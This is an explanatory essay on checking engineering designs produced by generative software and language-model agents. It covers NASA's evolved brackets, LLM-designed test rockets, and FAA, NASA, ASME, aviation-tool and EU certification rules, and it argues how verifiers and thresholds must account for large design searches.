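Many CAD companies sell "generative design" tools that don't learn from examples. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses one of them, Autodesk Fusion 360, in a process it calls Evolved Structures. McClelland (2023), in slides titled *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, shows that the software runs topology optimisation on requirements that an engineer enters, then turns the result into an editable CAD model, although McClelland (2022), under the same title, compares it with the image generator Dall-E.

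The tool calculates stress at each step of the optimisation, so it is not a generator trained to produce plausible designs. Tests of its parts show how well finite element analysis predicts the behaviour of unusual shapes, but they do not measure how often a diffusion or language model produces a sound part.

The best-documented example is an aluminium bracket that holds a mirror assembly on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope. It had to weigh about 0.2 kg and vibrate at no less than 100 Hz, and it had to survive the shock of the parachute opening. The predicted values are:

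| Design | Mass | Lowest natural frequency | Peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, first version | 0.59 kg | 137 Hz | 26 MPa |
| Engineers, third version | 0.27 kg | 65 Hz | 103 MPa |
| Software, for machining | 0.20 kg | 147 Hz | 15 MPa |
| Software, for 3D printing | 0.20 kg | 177 Hz | 11 MPa |

McClelland reports a threefold improvement in frequency per kilogram over the engineers' third version, which missed the frequency requirement and was hard to machine. Their first version met the requirement and was easy to machine, but it weighed almost three times the target. The software's designs are better than both, although the comparison covers only one bracket, on which two engineers spent two days.

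NASA had four versions of the bracket made, two by machining and two by 3D printing, and tested some of them. In vibration tests of three brackets, the lowest natural frequency was within 3% of the FEA prediction. But the brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load.

McClelland attributes the underestimate to using the highest stress at any single point of the mesh, which is cautious because most of the part carries far less. Natural frequency depends on the stiffness and mass of the whole part, so small local errors affect it less. FEA also wrongly predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, which was significantly stronger than both, possibly because the strength values for the printed metals came from manufacturers' data sheets. The strength of printed metal depends on the printing process.

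The errors in strength had no consequences here because the predicted stress in the machined bracket is about a twentieth of its aluminium's yield strength. Even a threefold error in the unsafe direction would have left a wide margin. A part designed close to its strength limit would be a harder test.

NASA had applied the process to 20 other parts by 2022. McClelland reports that further vibration tests also matched FEA and that the parts survived their required loads, but gives no figures. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) lists planned uses on the Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return missions.

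People still correct the software's designs. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* shows a part with four separate bolt areas that bent during machining, and suggests joining such areas even though this adds weight. On NASA's *Generative Design* page, he says the algorithm "can sometimes make structures too thin", so NASA analyses the parts again with its standard validation software. In the 2023 slides, McClelland warns that the requirements have to be right, but adds that human designs are no more robust against unplanned loads.

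### Four rockets from a language-model agent

In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) flew rockets that a language model had helped design. Their agent runs in Claude Code and uses OpenRocket to simulate the flight, build123d to build the CAD parts, and PrusaSlicer to estimate the weight of each printed part. With guidance from engineers, it designed four rockets between 0.8 and 1.15 m long. The team printed them in plastic and launched them near Pittsburgh on 3 May 2026.

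The agent's most important check before launch was stability, which depends on where air pressure and weight act on the rocket:

stability = (distance from nose to centre of pressure − distance from nose to centre of gravity) / diameter

Too low a value lets the rocket tumble, and too high a value makes it turn into the wind. Pak and colleagues recommend 1.00 to 1.25. Their four designs had values from 1.26 to 1.63, slightly above that range, and all four launched stably. Only two carried instruments:

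| | Rocket 1, predicted | Rocket 1, measured | Rocket 4, predicted | Rocket 4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height | 338.8 m | 276 m | 570.1 m | 479 m |
| Top speed | 76.4 m/s | 63.3 m/s | 115.2 m/s | 92.4 m/s |
| Greatest acceleration | 48.4 m/s² | 26.9 m/s² | 78.8 m/s² | 54.8 m/s² |

The rockets reached 81% and 84% of their predicted heights. The paper describes these results as consistent with the simulation, which is generous given that the rockets fell 16 to 19% short. The acceleration figures differ even more from the predictions, but they are probably less reliable because they came from altimeters.

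Two of the four rockets landed in good enough condition to fly again. Rocket 1's parachute charge fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of 10, when the rocket was already falling. The parachute opened with more force than planned, and the body broke apart. In Rocket 2, the section with the parachute did not separate, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. Rocket 3 landed intact in a tree and split while the team was retrieving it. Rocket 4 landed undamaged, but its design involved the most human input.

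None of the agent's three programs calculates stress in the body or tests whether the parachute section will separate, so both failures involved something the agent did not check. The cause of the first failure was partly outside the design, since the team blames the timing of the charge and recommends adjusting it more precisely. Manufacturing also made the rockets differ from the simulated ones. The printed bodies of Rockets 1 and 4 had cracks, which the team filled with epoxy before the launch.

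Physical tests are slow, so researchers have also asked whether a language model can predict their results. In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong (2026) gave a GPT model access to projects from the do-it-yourself website Instructables and compared its estimates of cost and performance with those from physical prototypes. Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers made the estimates significantly more accurate. Averaging can't remove an error that every estimate shares. The rocket simulations may contain such an error, since both measured flights fell short of the prediction by a similar proportion.

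## What certification rules require of a design check

The simulation of the language model's rockets overestimated their altitude by about a fifth. That error is tolerable for a hobby rocket, but a manufacturer that wants to certify an aircraft seat by simulation has to agree with the regulator beforehand on how much error is acceptable. Several safety-critical fields have rules for deciding this.

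### How much evidence a simulation needs

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model needs more credibility the more heavily people rely on it as evidence. Users of the standard first define the context of use, which covers the question the model helps answer and the other evidence available. They then judge how strongly the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. ASME says the standard aims to help users decide how much verification and validation is enough, since other standards already explain how to do both.

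The same stent simulation can therefore need different amounts of evidence. If engineers use it to pick one of three prototypes for laboratory tests, the tests will probably expose a mistake, but if it replaces the tests, a mistake could reach a patient.

SimuTech Group's *New ASME V&V 40 Standard for Medical Devices Released* counts 13 credibility factors in the standard. Some concern applicability, meaning how relevant the comparison between the model and tests is to the model's intended use. For the stent in the previous section, even perfect agreement with expansion tests would not show what happens during crimping.

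The US Food and Drug Administration recommends V&V 40 for device submissions, but its guidance covers only models based on physics or mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A manufacturer whose only evidence was a surrogate model would need another basis for relying on it.

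NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers the agency's models in general. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* counts 43 requirements in the standard, which projects can adapt to the risk, and describes a scoring scale from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A model scores 4 for validation only if all its outputs agree well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. ESRD, a simulation software company, explains that projects score the model's capability and its particular results separately. A good model can give poor results if its inputs are uncertain. The scores only rank the maturity of the process, so a model at level 4 is not twice as accurate as one at level 2.

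Uncertainty matters most close to a limit. If a simulation gives a stress of 220 MPa with an uncertainty of 10%, the true stress could be 242 MPa, above the 235 MPa limit for common steel. A manager who sees only the 220 MPa figure won't know this. The original standard (NASA, 2010) has one category of requirements for verification, validation and uncertainty, and a separate one for reporting to decision makers. NASA (2025) has since added advice on AI models to the standard's handbook.

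### When a simulation can replace a seat test

US rules require each type of airliner seat either to pass dynamic tests or to be shown to comply by "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", as quoted in *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. In the tests, a sled carrying the seat and a dummy reproduces the forces of an emergency landing.

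FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), which the FAA reissued with changes in November 2024, describes one acceptable way to do such an analysis. Manufacturers may propose others. The guidance gives simulation two roles:

- **Choosing what to test:** the simulation identifies the worst case, such as the most heavily loaded seat position. The manufacturer then tests that case.
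- **Replacing a test:** the simulation shows that a modified seat complies, provided that the original seat passed its tests.

A completely new seat therefore still needs a sled test, as does a seat with a significant change to the material of its floor attachments or to how they transfer load.

### Comparing the simulation with the original test

Before using a model in place of a test, the manufacturer must compare it with the tests of the original seat. Unless the two sides agree on other figures in advance, the FAA suggests these:

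| Quantity | Legal limit | Agreement between model and test |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion (HIC) | 1,000 | within 100 |
| Compression of the lower spine | 1,500 lb (6.7 kN) | within 10% |
| Compression of the thigh bone | 2,250 lb (10 kN) | within 10% |
| Critical floor loads, belt loads and deformation | varies | within 10% |

A simulation must match both the peak and the shape of the test curve over time. In one example in the guidance, the peaks differ by 0.3% but the curves differ by 60.4%, so the simulation does not reproduce what happened in the test.

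A worked example concerns a dummy in a front-row seat whose head hits a foam-covered wall. HIC combines the length of the impact with the average acceleration of the head, measured in g:

HIC = duration in seconds × (average acceleration)^2.5

The test gave an HIC of 700 and the simulation 650, which is within the permitted difference. But the simulated acceleration averaged 57.2 g, 12% below the 65.3 g in the test, and the simulated impact lasted 25 milliseconds instead of 20, so the two errors partly cancelled out. The match still meets the guidance, which limits the difference in timing to 5 milliseconds and sets no limit for the average acceleration.

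Engineers also may not validate the model against another validated model, which would rule out a surrogate compared only with FEA. They cannot use tests of a four-legged seat to validate a model of a three-legged one. Adjusting a model until it fits the test is calibration, which gives no confidence about untested conditions.

The FAA also warns that engineers should have little confidence in a model's predictions of failure if the model has been compared only with tests in which nothing broke or bent permanently. FEA likewise predicted the vibration of NASA's brackets far better than their strength.

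The manufacturer is responsible for choosing software that produces valid results, and should revalidate the model after changing the software version or the hardware. The guidance is less strict about the software itself. In its example, the developer has provided no formal statement that the code was verified, and the user simply attests that the code is acceptable.

### Allowing for scatter and lost strength

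Two identical crash tests give slightly different results. The FAA takes a typical spread of ±200 HIC units, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 67, and works out how low a result must be for 95% confidence that the true value is under the limit:

1,000 − 1.645 × 67 ≈ 890

It therefore recommends relying on a simulation only if the predicted HIC is below 890. With the older of two standard dummies, engineers also lower this limit by any amount the model underpredicted HIC. The model in the worked example underpredicted it by 50, so its future predictions must stay below 840.

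A separate rule limits how much strength a redesign can give up without a new test. It uses the margin of safety, which is the safety factor minus one:

margin = strength / load − 1

| Margin in the original seat | Smallest margin allowed after the redesign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or more | 0.5 | 1.2 → 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | half the original | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| 0.5 or less | three quarters of the original, and at least 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.3 |

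This rule matters for generators that save weight. If the verifier checks only that a part is strong enough, the search will tend to use up the whole margin. A seat leg's margin could fall from 0.8 to nearly zero, far below the 0.4 that the guidance accepts. In a closed loop, the software must also compare each version with the seat that passed the test, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, the margin could shrink from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.3 and 0.225, with every step appearing to comply.

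### When a software tool needs qualification

Aviation has a more general rule for engineers' software tools. DO-178C is the standard for software that runs on aircraft, and DO-330 covers how to qualify the tools that help to produce or check it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a user group of the bodies that publish the two standards, explains that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. According to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification is meant to ensure that the tool provides confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces.

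The required level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. Software at level A could cause a catastrophe, while a failure at level D has minor effects. Rapita Systems, which sells such tools, summarises the qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the unchecked tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
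|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates level A code needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies the code, but no qualification if engineers verify all of it. A tool that verifies the code needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, because it can miss an existing error but can't introduce one.

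For TQL-1 to TQL-4, the FAS confirms that tools used to build other tools also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. ARCHER, the Singaporean system described earlier, uses a language model to write programs that check building rules. By this standard, the model could remain unqualified if people verified each program thoroughly, but a high score on two sample buildings would probably not be enough.

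These rules cover aircraft software, so they don't directly apply to a bracket or a beam. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that other fields can define their own criteria for which tools need qualification and then use DO-330. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, refers to the same part of DO-178C in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

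### The engineer who seals the design

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the plans for most large buildings and public works, taking professional responsibility for the design. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans that are outside their competence or that were not prepared under their direction and control, with no exception for plans produced by software.

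The society's ethics board applied these principles to AI in Case 24-02 (2024). An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents and had reviewed them only at a high level. The client then found misaligned dimensions and noticed that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board considered the engineer's review inadequate but did not object to the use of AI as such.

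An engineer needs to know which loads the analysis used and which requirements nobody checked. A report listing 50 passed checks isn't enough, because it doesn't show a missing load case. The engineer can't inspect a language model's reasoning and doesn't have to, but should be able to check the critical results independently, for instance with a hand calculation like the one for the Sleipner wall.

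### European rules on AI in products

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that are safety components of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A safety component is now a part of a product or AI system that has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The definition excludes software used only for convenience or performance optimisation, unless the software's failure would endanger health and safety.

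These rules cover AI that is part of a product, such as a camera system that triggers a forklift's emergency brake, but not AI used to design the product, such as a language model that designed the bracket holding the brake. The language model is not covered even if the bracket could break, because the clause about dangerous failures is an exception to the exclusion for convenience software, and the definition still requires a component. The forklift must meet the safety requirements for machinery whichever tool its designers used.

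The main dates are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most of the new Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for safety components of products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Machinery sold before the first date falls under a 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The 2026 amendment did not move that date, and *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn 2026 webinar announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives it.

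The amendment moved AI in machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the new primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements to that regulation that provide a consistent level of protection. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

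Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers without guaranteed safeguards for two years, because a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't contain. AI requirements for other products also start in August 2028, but those for machinery still have to be written. In the *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone the assessment procedures for AI systems in machinery by at least 24 months, but the 2026 amendment does not do this.

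### A generated seat leg, component by component

Suppose a manufacturer wants to make the front leg of a certified airliner seat lighter. A language model writes a CAD program, a script measures the part, and a surrogate model discards unpromising designs. An agent then marks the surfaces where the loads act, and a crash simulation determines whether the design passes. The table shows how the FAA's seat guidance and, by analogy, the rules for software tools apply to these steps.

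| Component | What checks its output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writing the CAD program | Measuring script and crash simulation | No qualification, as long as they check every requirement |
| Agent marking the load surfaces | Nothing | An engineer's check, or surfaces fixed in advance |
| Measuring script | Nothing | Qualification as a checking tool |
| Surrogate that only discards designs | Crash simulation, for every design that remains | No qualification |
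| Surrogate that replaces the crash simulation | Nothing | Comparison with physical tests |
| Crash simulation | Sled test of the original seat | Validation, limits on lost margin, and revalidation after software changes |

A crash simulation does not test whether a seat leg will corrode or crack after years of vibration. An engineer has to check the language model's output separately against requirements like these.

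In Hephaestus-CCX, the agent that generated the design also chose the surfaces where loads were applied. This is easy to overlook because the surfaces look like an input to the simulation. If the agent applies a load too close to a support, the simulation will calculate the stress correctly for that setup, but that stress will be lower than in the real part. The agent is therefore part of the check on its own design, and an engineer should review its choice of surfaces too.

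This arrangement lets the manufacturer switch to a newer language model without repeating the validation, although a new version of the simulation software does require revalidation.

### Whether the generator can remain unqualified

The tool rules support the view that a qualified verifier is enough, because they don't require a tool to be qualified if someone verifies its output. The seat guidance likewise has no requirement about where the idea for a modified seat came from. Companies already accept that a junior engineer's drawing may contain mistakes, as long as someone competent checks it. Qualifying a large language model to TQL-1 would also be extremely difficult, so a rule that required it would in effect ban such generators.

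The opposing view is that these rules assume a modest number of designs. A checking tool needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5 because a faulty design gets through only if the design contains an error and the tool misses it, but a generator that proposes thousands of designs will almost certainly produce such an error. The FAA's threshold of 890 would then be too high because of the optimiser's curse. If a simulation's errors vary between designs with the same standard deviation of 67, a single candidate with a true HIC of 1,000 has a 5% chance of scoring below 890, but the lowest score among 100 such independent candidates has a 99.4% chance of falling below it. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a threshold of about 780.

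Similar designs share many of their errors, so 100 variants of one leg count as fewer than 100 independent candidates. But the FAA guidance has no adjustment for the number of designs tried, so a manufacturer could follow it exactly without mentioning that the submitted leg was the best of 10,000.

A search can also produce designs outside the conditions for which engineers validated the model. ESRD stress that a mathematical model is reliable only within the range for which its users calibrated it. For example, a generator may find that a leg with an extra strut scores better, but the load would then take a different path from the one in the original test. A script could reject such designs before the simulation if engineers write down the validated conditions precisely, including the number of legs, the materials and the joints.

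The first view is therefore sound only if the verifier also checks that each design lies within the range for which the verifier was validated, and if its thresholds allow for the size of the search. A sled test of the final design would provide stronger evidence, because the design was selected for its simulated score before the test took place, so random variation in the test could not have affected the selection.
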